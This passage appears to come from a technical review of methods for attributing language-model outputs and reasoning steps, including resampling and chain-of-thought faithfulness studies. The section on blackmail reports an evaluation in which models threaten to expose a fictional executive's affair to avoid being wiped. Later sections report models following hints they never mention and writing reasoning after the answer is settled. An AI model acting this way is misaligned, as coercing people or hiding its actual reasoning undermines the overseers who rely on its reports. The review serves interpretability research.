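$$\Delta(PV) = \bar{P}\,\Delta V + \Delta P\,\bar{V}.$$

If the weight falls from 0.6 in the original run to 0.2 in the masked run, and the value falls from 3 to 1, their product falls by 1.6. The change in value times the average weight accounts for 0.8 of this, and the change in weight times the average value accounts for the other 0.8. Similar rules cover the network's other operations. DeltaTrace applies these rules backward from the score to the prompt, and the tokens' shares always add up to the measured change.

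Tokens that made the response less likely have negative shares, and shares can be summed over sentences and passages. Because DeltaTrace masks all the sources together, it can detect evidence that removing one part at a time would miss, such as a late train and stopped buses when either is reason enough to take a taxi.

Only the total is exact in this sense. Splitting a joint effect equally is a reasonable convention, but another rule would give different shares with the same sum. The shares also depend on which token is used as the mask.

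Liang and colleagues compared seven methods on Qwen3-8B, using the examples that Pan and colleagues had released. DeltaTrace had the lowest RISE score on 10 of 13 tasks and the lowest MAS score on 11. FlashTrace did better on RISE in the other three tasks, which all require the model to find numbers filed under several keys in a long text. The table shows these three tasks and three others.

| Task | RISE, FlashTrace | RISE, DeltaTrace | Evidence recovered, FlashTrace | Evidence recovered, DeltaTrace |
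|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find numbers for 2 keys | 0.068 | 0.072 | 46% | 67% |
| Find numbers for 4 keys | 0.113 | 0.145 | 40% | 47% |
| Find numbers for 8 keys | 0.352 | 0.429 | 8% | 14% |
| Find 8 numbers for one key | 0.183 | 0.116 | 20% | 25% |
| Competition mathematics | 0.349 | 0.232 | – | – |
| MoreHopQA | 0.128 | 0.070 | – | – |

With eight keys, DeltaTrace recovered more of the known evidence but did clearly worse on deletion, and the same happened on a second model, Qwen3.5-9B. Recovery counts only the sentences that the task's designers inserted, while deletion measures the effect on the probability of the response, which can depend on anything in the prompt.

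How much evidence a method recovers also depends on which tokens are ranked. On two of the variable-tracking tasks, Pan and colleagues reported that the older flow-tracing method recovered 14% and 25% of the evidence, compared with 70% and 76% for FlashTrace. When Liang and colleagues ranked only the tokens of the passage itself, the older method recovered 81% and 70%, and FlashTrace recovered 72% and 68%. The older method may therefore have scored poorly largely because it gave high ranks to tokens outside the passage, such as those in the question.

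### Following every path

FlashTrace stops after a few hops. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, argue that this misses evidence that reaches the answer along many weak paths. Their method, VTRACE, is for models that take images as well as text, and it treats each small patch of an image as a token. It first builds a table $W$ of the direct credit that each token gives to every later one. Multiplying $W$ by itself gives the credit along all two-step paths, multiplying again gives three-step paths, and so on. Every step leads to a later token, so the series must end, and its sum has a simple form:

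$$W + W^2 + W^3 + \cdots = (I - W)^{-1} - I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. For example, suppose a patch showing a police badge gives the answer 0.1 directly. It also gives 0.5 to the word "badge" in the reasoning, which gives 0.4 to the answer. The indirect path adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the total is 0.3.

In one example, the important evidence was an officer's cap. It ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct credit, 51st by the strongest single path, and second by the sum of all paths. More generally, the image received 0.7% of the credit for the answer directly, 1.6% when paths of up to two steps were included, 6.2% with up to eight steps, and 8.5% with all paths.

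These percentages depend partly on how the method weights long paths. Of the weights Yuan and colleagues tried, counting long paths in full worked best for VTRACE, while about 0.5 per step worked best when they added the same calculation to the older flow-tracing method. Removing the indirect paths worsened VTRACE's average deletion score from 0.187 to 0.273. Extra hops didn't improve FlashTrace's deletion scores, however, so the benefit of following indirect paths may depend on the task or on how a method measures direct credit.

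VTRACE is also designed to divide credit fairly between images and text, because existing methods rank almost no image patches near the top. It masks the image, the text, and both together, and records how far the log-probability drops each time. If the drops are 2, 5 and 9 nats, the image's share is 3 nats, the average of the drop from masking it alone (2) and the further drop from masking it after the text (9 − 5 = 4). The text's share, calculated the same way, is 6 nats. VTRACE then scales the image scores so that they sum to a third of the total.

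### Credit between reasoning steps

The methods so far concentrate on which parts of the input mattered. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also measure how each reasoning step affects every later one. Their method, AttriCoT, splits the prompt and the response into units such as sentences. It removes one unit at a time, runs the model over the remaining text and records the average log-probability of each later unit. It then fits a linear model:

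$$\ln p(\text{unit } t) \approx \gamma_t + \sum_{s < t} \beta_{s,t}\, I_s,$$

where $I_s$ is 1 if unit $s$ is present and 0 if it is not, and $\gamma_t$ is a constant. The coefficient $\beta_{s,t}$ is the importance of unit $s$ for unit $t$. If the program only ever removes one unit at a time, this coefficient is simply the fall in log-probability when unit $s$ is missing. AttriCoT needs one run per unit and no access to the model's internals.

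The resulting table shows how a model's reliance on the prompt changes over its reasoning. In four reasoning models, this reliance started high, fell gradually, and then rose to a second peak about 50% to 80% of the way through. Wei and colleagues think the models return to the question to check an answer they have already reached, but haven't yet tested this.

The researchers evaluated the rankings by removing the earlier units ranked most important and measuring how far the log-probability of each later unit fell. On school mathematics problems, AttriCoT scored 3% to 19% higher than the better version of the closest competing method, which uses KL divergence to measure the effect of masking a sentence. The two methods scored nearly the same on logic puzzles. The researchers also asked each model to rank the units of its own reasoning by importance. On the school mathematics problems, these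 rankings scored at most about half as high as AttriCoT's.

A linear model can't represent redundancy between two steps. If the reasoning derives 102 twice, removing either derivation may change very little, so both look unimportant. AttriCoT can also remove units in pairs, but this improved its scores only slightly, and a linear model would still treat a pair's effect as the sum of two separate effects.

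### What deletion scores test

A good deletion score shows that the highly ranked tokens affect the probability of the model's response, so a ranking that only looks convincing should score poorly. The test also works whether or not the response is correct. Pan and colleagues kept only correct answers for their main tests, arguing that flawed reasoning could add noise, but FlashTrace kept its advantage when they included wrong answers. VTRACE's deletion scores were nearly the same for correct and incorrect answers (0.171 and 0.176).

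A deletion test's score covers every token in the response, including those that have little to do with the answer. If a prompt says "Reply in French", masking those words lowers the probability of almost every word in the reply. The test therefore gives the instruction a high importance score, even if the model would have reached the same conclusion in English.

The test also leaves the written reasoning in place when it masks the input. If the reasoning begins by copying out the eight prices, masking them in the prompt makes that first line unlikely, but the model can read the copied prices from then on. The test can confirm that the input mattered for the first line, but it doesn't check whether attribution was carried correctly through the later steps to the answer. This might be why extra hops made so little difference to FlashTrace's scores.

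Negative credit gets very little testing. The evaluations by Liang and colleagues and by Yuan and colleagues adjust the deletion curve so that it can never rise. Masking a token with negative credit should make the response more likely, but the score doesn't include that increase.

A half-masked prompt is also very different from the model's normal input, so part of the fall in probability may come from the unusual input rather than the missing evidence. Some methods also resemble the test much more than others. DeltaTrace divides the same quantity that its deletion test measures and uses the same mask, and AttriCoT's coefficients are falls in log-probability, which its evaluation also measures. Their good scores show that they predict this effect well, but not that they would do as well under a different definition of importance.

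### One text, held fixed

All these methods hold the response fixed and explain its score, so they don't explain why the model wrote that response instead of another.

Suppose a model solves a problem with algebra 80% of the time and geometry 20% of the time, and a researcher wants to explain one of the algebra solutions. Masking the numbers in the problem lowers the log-probability of this solution by 50 nats, because the model can no longer predict them when they appear in the solution. Masking the phrase "solve for x" lowers the chance of choosing algebra from 80% to 40%, a drop of only ln 2, or 0.69 nats. By this measure, the numbers get over 70 times as much credit as the phrase. But the phrase explains the choice of algebra and the numbers don't, because a geometry solution would also have become much less likely without them.

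This account also leaves out the randomness of sampling. A method that followed every path back to the prompt would attribute the story about the late train entirely to the prompt. Yet the same prompt leads to a story about an early train three times in ten, and the difference is due only to a random draw.

Removing a reasoning step while keeping the steps after it has a similar limit. If a researcher deletes "17 × 6 = 102", a later line that uses 102 becomes less likely, so the deleted step looks important. But a model running freely might redo the multiplication and reach the same answer. Wei and colleagues call what they measure local causality because it concerns one given trace, not the range of traces the model could have written. To find out whether the step changed the outcome, a researcher has to resample, letting the model write new continuations without the step.

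## Finding the decisive steps by resampling

To resample a reasoning trace, a researcher cuts it at a sentence, has the model write many new continuations from that point, and counts how often each final answer comes up.

### Cutting a trace at a sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used this procedure to measure the importance of each sentence in a trace. For a sentence $S_i$, it has three steps:

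1. The model writes 100 continuations from the point just before $S_i$. Each opens with a newly sampled sentence $T_i$.
2. The model writes 100 continuations from the point just after $S_i$.
3. The researcher compares the final answers in the two sets.

Each set serves twice, because the continuations that follow one sentence are also the continuations that precede the next.

The new sentence $T_i$ often repeats $S_i$ in other words, and a continuation that opens this way reveals little about what happens without $S_i$. Bogdan and colleagues therefore leave such continuations out. They use a program that converts each sentence into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning, and they treat two sentences as different if their cosine similarity is below 0.8, the median in their data. They call the result counterfactual importance:

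$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_i \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\big\|\;p(A_i)\,\big].$$

Here $A_i$ is the final answer when the trace contains $S_i$, $A'_i$ is the final answer when the model resamples from just before $S_i$, and $T_i \not\approx S_i$ means that the resampled sentence $T_i$ differs in meaning from $S_i$.

Suppose a trace contains "Let me set up an equation", and 80 of 100 continuations sampled after this sentence reach the right answer. Another 100 continuations are sampled from just before it. Of these, 60 open with a similar sentence, and 48 of those 60 succeed. The other 40 open differently, and only 8 of them succeed. Comparing the full sets gives 80% against 56%, and leaving the similar openings out of the second set gives 80% against 20%. If every failure produces the same wrong answer, the first difference is 0.15 nats and the second is 0.83 nats.

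The filter also discards data. If nearly every continuation repeats the sentence, few are left to compare, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that their estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten remain.

### Plans and second thoughts

The main experiment used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, the researchers took one correct and one incorrect trace, averaging 144 sentences. A language model sorted the sentences by function. Sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or went back on earlier work had higher counterfactual importance than those that recalled facts or carried out calculations. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

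An older technique ranks the sentences differently. The researcher interrupts the trace after each sentence, forces the model to answer immediately, and records how the answers change. Calculations matter most by this measure because they give the model a number it can report right away, while a plan doesn't help it answer until it has carried the plan out.

In one trace, the model has to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasons that each of the five digits takes four bits, which suggests 20. But 6 is 110 in binary, so the leading digit takes only three bits, and the right answer is 19. From sentence 6 to sentence 12, the share of continuations that reach 19 steadily declines. In sentence 13, the model decides to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, and the share rises sharply. Forced answering does not detect this rise, because the model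 has not yet converted anything at that point.

The same rollouts can show how one sentence affects another. Bogdan and colleagues compare how often a later sentence, or one close to it in meaning, appears with and without the earlier one. In a problem about counting digits on page numbers, the remark "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" raised the chance of several later checks by 25 to 32 percentage points.

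The researchers checked the resampling results with two methods based on the model's internal attention. The first uses attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention. Some of these, which they call receiver heads, concentrate on a few earlier sentences, usually ones that express planning, doubt or checking. Disabling the 512 strongest receiver heads, out of 1,920 heads in the model, cut its accuracy from 64% to 28%, while disabling 512 other heads from the same layers cut it to 37%. The second method keeps the text fixed, blocks all attention to one sentence and measures how the predictions for later sentences change.

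Both methods agree only loosely with resampling. The rank correlations were 0.22 for receiver heads and 0.20 for blocked attention, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial, because the methods measure different aspects of influence and resampling is noisy. Still, this level of agreement is weak evidence that any particular sentence singled out by one method is influential.

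### Sentences that come back

The filter checks only the first new sentence. If resampling removes an idea from sentence 13, the model may write it at sentence 15 instead and reach the same answer. The idea then looks unimportant, even though every successful continuation depends on it.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, deal with this by removing the idea repeatedly. They resample from the target sentence and search the new continuation for the sentence closest in meaning to the target. If the match is close enough, they resample again from the matching sentence. They continue until the idea does not return or they reach a set limit. The number of rounds the idea survives is its resilience.

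They then define a stricter measure, counterfactual++ importance, which uses only continuations in which the idea never returns:

$$\text{importance}{+}{+}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_i \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\;\big\|\;p(A_i)\,\big].$$

The stricter condition also has a drawback. Filtering on the whole continuation can select continuations for how they end, which filtering on the opening sentence avoids because that sentence comes before everything else. If a model never mentions algebra in any form, it has almost certainly used another method, and the measure attributes the whole difference in outcomes to the one sentence that first proposed algebra.

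### Why the models chose blackmail

Macar and colleagues used these measures on a test scenario that Anthropic published in 2025. A model acting as an email assistant at a fictional company reads that Kyle, the chief technology officer, will wipe it at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose him, and their reasoning often includes sentences such as "My primary goal is survival." A reader would naturally take such a sentence as the reason for the threat.

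The researchers tested four reasoning models. For each one, they collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail and generated 100 rollouts per sentence. A language model sorted the final responses into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

Sentences about self-preservation had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was about 0.001 to 0.003 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, 0.003 nats means the probability of any outcome differs by at most about 4 percentage points. Plan-making sentences, such as a proposal to email Kyle and threaten to reveal the affair, had higher importance. On the simpler measure, which filters only the first new sentence, all categories looked about equally important.

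Part of the result for plans is built into the stricter measure, since a model that never writes anything like a blackmail plan is unlikely to send a blackmail email. But the same selection makes the result for self-preservation more convincing. If talk of survival were even moderately correlated with blackmail, choosing only continuations without such talk should have changed the outcomes, but it barely did. Inserting extra self-preservation sentences also had almost no effect.

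The numbers may also be this small because the outcome was already nearly settled at many of these sentences, which would leave any one sentence little room to change it. If blackmail were 50% likely, two sets of 100 rollouts from the same point would differ by about 0.01 nats on average through chance alone, which is well above these numbers.

Macar and colleagues describe their result as a null finding about sentences, not as proof that self-preservation plays no part. Removing "My primary goal is survival" leaves the emails about the wipe in the prompt, and the model can respond to them without stating a motive. The categories also overlap, since one example of a plan is to threaten Kyle "unless he cancels the wipe", which is aimed at survival. The evidence is therefore strong that the declarations did little, but much weaker on what the models were trying to achieve.

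### Inserting sentences

Researchers can also add a sentence and see whether it changes what the model does next. In many earlier studies, they wrote the sentence themselves. Macar and colleagues compared four ways of inserting a thought that might deter a model from blackmail, such as a doubt or an ethical concern. Three were off-policy, with the sentence written by hand, taken from another model's trace, or taken from the same model's reasoning in a different context. For the on-policy method, they had the model generate many candidate sentences at the insertion point and kept those with the intended meaning.

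The off-policy sentences mostly had little effect on the blackmail rate. On-policy sentences had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail. The same was true in a scenario where the model could expose the affair to others. The researchers also checked the text around each insertion, and the table shows how often the model continued as if the sentence were not there.

| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail | Exposing the affair | Mathematics |
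|---|---|---|---|
| The model at that point (on-policy) | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Same model, different context | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |

In one trace, the researchers inserted "Actually, I'm not sure about this" after a sentence reporting that only Kyle could start the wipe. That sentence contained nothing to be unsure about, and the model went on discussing Kyle's keycard. An on-policy doubt is more likely to fit. For example, after the model speculated that Kyle's lover might have his passcode, it wrote "However, that's speculative" and turned to a different plan. Some of the advantage of on-policy sentences may therefore come from their more relevant content, and not only from how likely the model was to write them.

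In decisions like these, the hand edits used in older studies can make the written reasoning look less influential than it is. If the answer stays the same after an edit, the model may have ignored the inserted sentence because it didn't fit, or corrected it a few lines later, while still relying on sentences of its own.

The objection is weaker for mathematics, where the model ignored handwritten sentences least often and on-policy sentences most often. The on-policy sentences still had a slightly larger average effect on the surrounding text. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context.

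### Importance as advantage

KL divergence can't show whether a sentence moved the model toward its final answer or away from it. It also rises when probability shifts between two answers that the model did not give. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, instead borrow a measure from reinforcement learning, called advantage:

$$A = Q - V.$$

$V$ is the probability that a continuation from just before a step reaches the trace's own final answer, and $Q$ is the same probability just after the step. Because both use the trace's own answer, they measure what the model did, whether or not it was right. The researchers also ran a version that uses the correct answer instead.

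In the example of the equation, $V$ is 56% and $Q$ is 80%, so the advantage is 24 percentage points. The comparison with only the different openings gave 80% against 20%, a gap of 60 points. Du and colleagues prove how the two are related. If the model writes the step with probability $\pi$, and continuations without it succeed with probability $\bar{Q}$, then $V = \pi Q + (1-\pi)\bar{Q}$, and therefore

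$$Q - V = (1-\pi)(Q - \bar{Q}).$$

With $\pi$ at 60%, the advantage is 0.4 × 60 = 24 points. If the model wrote the sentence 99% of the time, the advantage would be only 0.6 points, although leaving the sentence out would do just as much damage. A step can therefore be essential to a solution and have almost no advantage. Advantage better explains why this run turned out differently from others, while the 60-point gap better explains what the model needs to succeed.

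Du and colleagues estimated the probabilities from 50 rollouts at each step, where a step is a block of text between blank lines. In one long geometry solution, two steps look very similar. Step 220 raises the possibility of an error in the problem setup and proposes a check. Step 305 raises the possibility that the error is in the coordinates of point A. Step 220 had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer, while step 305 uncovered a wrong sign and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

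Decisive steps are rare. In solutions by a 1.7-billion-parameter model, 1.8% of steps changed the probability by clearly more than 10 points, and only about 0.5% did when the model's reasoning mode was on. In correct solutions with reasoning mode on, calculations and expressions of doubt were the most likely to be decisive. This result agrees with *Thought Anchors* about doubt but not about calculation, so the ranking of sentence types seems to depend on the model and the measure.

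Reasoning mode also raised from 24% to 61% the share of solutions that had a high chance of being correct from the first step. Du and colleagues conclude that the model had effectively solved more of the problems before it began to write. But every rollout from the first step includes full reasoning, so a high starting probability shows that the model's reasoning reliably succeeds, not whether the model needed it. A high starting probability also leaves little for advantage to measure, so the method is most informative on problems that the model sometimes fails.

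### Cost and sampling error

With reasoning mode on, the traces for competition problems had a median of about 300 steps. At 50 rollouts per step, one trace requires 15,000 continuations. These are on average about half as long as the original trace, so explaining it requires generating about 7,500 times as much text as it contains. The figure for *Thought Anchors* is similar, with 144 sentences and 100 rollouts for each.

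Even with this many rollouts, the estimate of a single step's effect is imprecise. When the probability is near 50%, the difference between two sets of 50 rollouts has a standard error of 10 percentage points, and the smallest jump a standard test would detect 80% of the time is 28 points. Detecting a 10-point jump takes about 390 rollouts per step, or almost 120,000 for a trace of 300 steps. Comparing a copy with its model takes the same 390 rollouts to detect a difference of that size. Testing the 300 steps separately at the usual 5% threshold would produce about 15 false alarms if no step had any effect.

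Du and colleagues reduce the error by combining neighboring steps. They assume the probability stays level for long stretches and changes only in occasional jumps. They use changepoint detection, which divides the trace into the level stretches that best fit the counts, with a penalty for each extra jump. A level stretch of 25 steps contains 1,250 rollouts, enough to detect a 10-point jump at its edge. The researchers keep a jump only if it exceeds 10 points with at least 95% probability and they can assign it to a single step.

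To test the method, they split the rollouts in half and repeated the analysis. Between 97% and 99% of the steps they identified in one half passed again in the other, compared with 10% to 36% when they tested each step separately. The steps the method finds are therefore reliable, but it misses many others. In simulations, it found 96% of 30-point jumps but only about half of 15-point ones.

Resampling takes less compute when it measures average effects across many traces instead of explaining any one trace. Macar and colleagues used this approach on a model deciding whether to interview job applicants. For each résumé and applicant name, they generated 500 traces and continued each trace only once from every sentence. They then grouped sentences with similar meanings and averaged over each group. In one case, the reminder that the question was only whether to interview the applicant raised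 the chance of a yes by 7.5 percentage points. "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a no 99% of the time but had almost no effect on the answer, because the earlier reasoning had already determined it.

Wei and colleagues, whose own method removes steps from a fixed text, correctly object that resampling takes a lot of compute. They also object that it does not attribute one step to another, but the sentence-to-sentence comparison in *Thought Anchors* does. That comparison, however, mixes direct effects with effects that pass through other sentences.

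### Judging importance by reading

Reading a step takes far less compute than resampling it, and developers already use language models to grade reasoning step by step. Du and colleagues tested whether these judges can identify the decisive steps. Each judge received the question, the correct answer, the full solution and one step, and estimated that step's advantage. The researchers scored how well the estimates ranked the decisive steps above the rest. A random ranking scores about 0.02, the share of steps that are decisive, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

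No judge could score 1 in practice, because the measured advantages contain sampling error. To find a realistic maximum, the researchers used the advantages from half of the rollouts to predict the decisive steps in the other half. This gave a noise ceiling of about 0.6. The best judge, a model with 27 billion parameters, scored 0.065.

Training models on measured values from other problems helped mainly on solutions with wrong answers, where scores rose to between 0.28 and 0.30, about half of the ceiling. On correct solutions, scores reached only 0.065 to 0.10. Du and colleagues suggest that some of the success on wrong solutions may come from an easy pattern, since the decisive step there is often the one that states the final answer.

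They conclude that the text only partly shows which steps matter. This fits the definition of advantage, which depends on what the model would otherwise have written. The sentence "maybe my error is in the coordinates" doesn't show how often the model would have found the error without writing it. Still, the largest judge had only 32 billion parameters, so the scores don't show how well a stronger model could identify the important steps from the text.

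### Hidden computation and gradual influence

Resampling identifies the text that mattered, but not the computation that produced it. Sentence 13 changed the course of the binary problem, but the rollouts don't show why the model decided to convert the number at that point. The model may also have settled on an answer internally before writing the sentence that appears to decide it. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) tries to measure the importance of this computation by making targeted changes to the model's parameters and observing how its confidence in the answer changes. The method assumes that the model has already formed a prediction of its next step and of the reasoning to follow.

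Resampling one sentence at a time can also miss influence that builds up gradually. Suppose the probability of an answer rises by one percentage point at each of 40 sentences. Comparing the beginning and the end would easily reveal the 40-point rise, but detecting one sentence's contribution would take about 39,000 rollouts at each cut. Macar and colleagues found such a gradual rise when they traced the effect of a misleading hint in the prompt. Among the wrong answers that Du and colleagues collected with reasoning mode on, 59% developed gradually and 24% through one sudden jump.

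Changepoint detection handles gradual change badly because it looks for level stretches. When Du and colleagues simulated a steady rise over five steps, the program labeled at least one step as decisive in 81% of cases. They estimate that up to 13% of reasoning-mode traces contain such rises. In those traces, a step the program labels as decisive may have contributed no more than the steps around it.

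## How far written reasoning stays faithful along its length

A model writes its reasoning trace while it works, so the trace can be a good explanation at one point and a misleading one at another. It may omit something that influenced every sentence, or contain further deliberation after the model has settled on an answer. Researchers have looked for both failures and tried to locate them within the trace.

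### Moving a biased trace to a clean prompt

Macar and colleagues studied hints that a model followed without mentioning them. They gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and added a false hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." The model answered each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without. The researchers kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of answers matching the hint by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked a reasoning trace that reached the hinted answer and never mentioned the hint.

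They then copied each trace, one sentence at a time, into a prompt that had the question but no hint. The model wrote 100 continuations after the first sentence, another 100 after the first two, and so on to the end. Because the hint was gone, only the copied text could make the model more likely to give the hinted answer.

The share of hinted answers rose over the trace, usually gradually rather than at any one sentence. The model tended to continue in the direction of the transplanted text rather than spot a flaw in it and turn back. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. The hint also seems to have made the model less likely to reconsider, because "Wait" appeared 30% less often in traces the model wrote with a hint.

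Some of the rise occurred because the researchers chose traces that ended at the hinted answer, so the last cuts were almost certain to produce it. A trace that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would also show a rise, and comparing the two would show how much the hint adds. The more informative results are that the rise was gradual and that the text still carried the bias after the hint was removed.

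### How sound steps add up to a biased answer

At each sentence, a model has several reasonable ways to continue. For example, it can choose which fact to recall or whether to question a claim. Suppose it recalls 25 true facts, each supporting one of two plausible answers, A or B, and picks the answer with more support. Without a hint, each fact has a 50% chance of supporting B, so the model picks B half the time. If a hint raises that chance to 60%, the model picks B 85% of the time, even though every sentence it writes is still true and relevant.

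A reader would struggle to notice the hint's effect, because it changes each choice by only 0.02 nats, or 0.5 nats over all 25. If half of all traces had a hint, even a reader who knew both sets of probabilities exactly would be right only 69% of the time when judging from a single trace whether it had one. Checking each sentence for errors would not help. To see the bias, a reader would have to compare many traces written with and without the hint.

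Macar and colleagues saw a similar effect in an experiment on job applicants. The name on a résumé changed how often the model made particular remarks about the résumé, and they note that models almost never mention such biases.

### Decoding the answer before the text gives it

A trace can also mislead about when the model reached its answer. Researchers test for this with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the final answer from the network's internal activity. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, built probes for yes-or-no questions. They averaged the activity at the last token before the reasoning began, separately for questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and "no", and took the difference:

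$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}.$$

The probe scores a new question by how closely the activity points in the direction $w$. The researchers tested five models on four tasks. On three of the tasks, the probe scored a random "yes" question higher than a random "no" question over 90% of the time, with one exception at 81%. On the fourth, logical deduction, it did so 69% to 88% of the time, where chance is 50%. Written reasoning also helped most on this task, raising one model's accuracy from 65% to 90%.

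A successful probe shows only that the answer is predictable, which is unsurprising for an easy question. To test whether the models used the information the probe detected, Cox and colleagues added $w$ to the network's activity or subtracted it while the model wrote. This flipped many answers, more than equally large changes in unrelated directions did. The reasoning often changed to match. For example, one steered model called Lionel Messi a basketball player and then gave the wrong answer that followed. However, the researchers steered at every token of the trace, so the flips don't prove that the activity before the first token had already fixed the answer. In a reasoning model, steering flipped few answers.

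A model's answer can depend on its written reasoning even when the answer is predictable before the reasoning is written. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. But when they substituted faulty reasoning on a task about spotting anachronisms, every model changed more than half of its answers.

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) found similar early signals for decisions about whether to use a software tool. Steering reversed between 7% and 79% of the decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, and the written reasoning often justified the new choice.

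### Performative reasoning

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how early the final answer can be predicted during the reasoning of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. They cut each reasoning trace at many points and predicted the answer in three ways: using a probe that read the model's internal activity, prompting the model to answer immediately, and having a second language model read the text so far and report which answer, if any, the text had settled on. If the first two methods succeed well before the third, the model continues to write as if undecided after its answer has become predictable, which the researchers call performative reasoning.

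It was common on MMLU questions, which mostly require recall. On a question about the term "New World Order", DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall what the term meant and went through all four options three times, although the probe had predicted its final answer with over 90% confidence from the start. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together.

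Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe's accuracy and the text reader's accuracy rose along the trace. A gap near zero between the two rates means that the text revealed the answer about as fast as the model reached it. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so performative reasoning in that model decreased on the hard questions but didn't disappear.

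Models seem to express doubt more often when their answers are unsettled. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout. About 2.0% of the steps in these traces contained a reconsideration, a sudden realization or a change of course, compared with 4.5% in the other traces. However, Boppana and colleagues found that these expressions didn't consistently come before or after shifts in the probe's prediction, so a particular "wait" doesn't show when the model's internal answer changed.

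They also tested how much of the text was needed by stopping the model once the probe reached a set confidence. On MMLU, a 95% threshold kept 97% of the model's accuracy with 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, an 80% threshold also kept 97% of the accuracy, with half the tokens. Much of the later text was therefore unnecessary on average, but it changed the outcome on some questions.

### Counting the steps that match

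Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, checked two yes-or-no signals after every reasoning step. The first is on if the network's intermediate activity, converted directly into token probabilities, gives the correct answer a probability above 30%. The second is on if the correct answer has appeared in the text. If the first signal comes on at step 4 of a ten-step trace and the second at step 10, they match on four steps (1 to 3 and 10), or 40%. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, the signals matched on an average of 61.9% of steps.

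This doesn't mean that 61.9% of reasoning steps are faithful, because both signals concern the correct answer, which may not be the model's own. If a model settles on a wrong answer at step 2 and writes 20 more steps, both signals may stay off, in which case the trace gets a perfect score. The measure therefore mixes errors in the model's answer with errors in how the trace represents the model's reasoning, although the researchers reduce this problem by separating right and wrong answers. The text signal also comes on when the model mentions the correct answer only as one of several options.

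In 58% of about 168,000 mismatches, the network's signal barely changed during the step. Li and colleagues call these steps confabulated and interpret them as text written after the model had decided. The best evidence is that cutting a trace at such a step gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it at a random step, so many of these steps contribute little. But 85% of confabulated steps occurred without premature convergence, the researchers' term for the signal settling at least two steps before the text gives the answer. The category therefore probably includes more than reasoning that continues after a decision.

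### Does reasoning stop mattering near the end?

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, report a "reasoning horizon" at 70% to 85% of a chain's length, after which further steps have little effect on the answer or even harm it.

They put an error into one step, such as "15 × 2 = 32", remove all the steps after it, and measure how much less the model favors the correct answer. The measure uses logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. If $m$ is the gap between the correct answer's logit and that of its strongest rival, then the effect of corrupting step $k$ is

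$$\text{effect}(k) = 100 \times \frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupt}}}{|m_{\text{clean}}|}.$$

If the gap falls from 4 to 1, the effect is 75%. If it grows from 4 to 6, the effect is −50%, which means the model favored the correct answer more strongly without the intact reasoning. Ye and colleagues also divide every gap by a constant for each model, but the constant cancels in this ratio.

They define the horizon as the step with the largest average effect, leaving out the first step. The table shows where it fell.

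| Task | Steps | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 8 | 6 (75%) | 5 (63%) | 6 (75%) |
| Matching brackets | 12 | 11 (92%) | 11 (92%) | 9 (75%) |
| Logic | 16 | 16 (100%) | 16 (100%) | 11 (69%) |

Only three of the nine results are between 70% and 85%. In two others, the peak is the last step, so no decline can follow it.

The definition also guarantees some decline in the other cases, because every value after a maximum is lower. Even if all steps mattered equally and the measurements differed only by chance, one step would have the largest effect and the later ones would look less important. Ye and colleagues compared their horizons with the point of steepest decline and found them never more than one step apart. But a steep drop often comes just after a peak, so this isn't an independent test.

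Removing the steps after an error also makes the results harder to interpret. An error in step 2 of 8 leaves the model with only one correct step, while an error in step 7 leaves it with six, which may be enough to answer. Late steps can therefore seem unimportant even if the model normally uses them. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate this effect from a real difference in how much the model relies on early and late steps.

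The experiment also used small, older models and chains of at most 16 steps. Current traces often run to hundreds of steps and include checks that can change the result late in the trace. The early-stopping results suggest that the point where more text stops helping varies by question and is not a fixed percentage of the trace.

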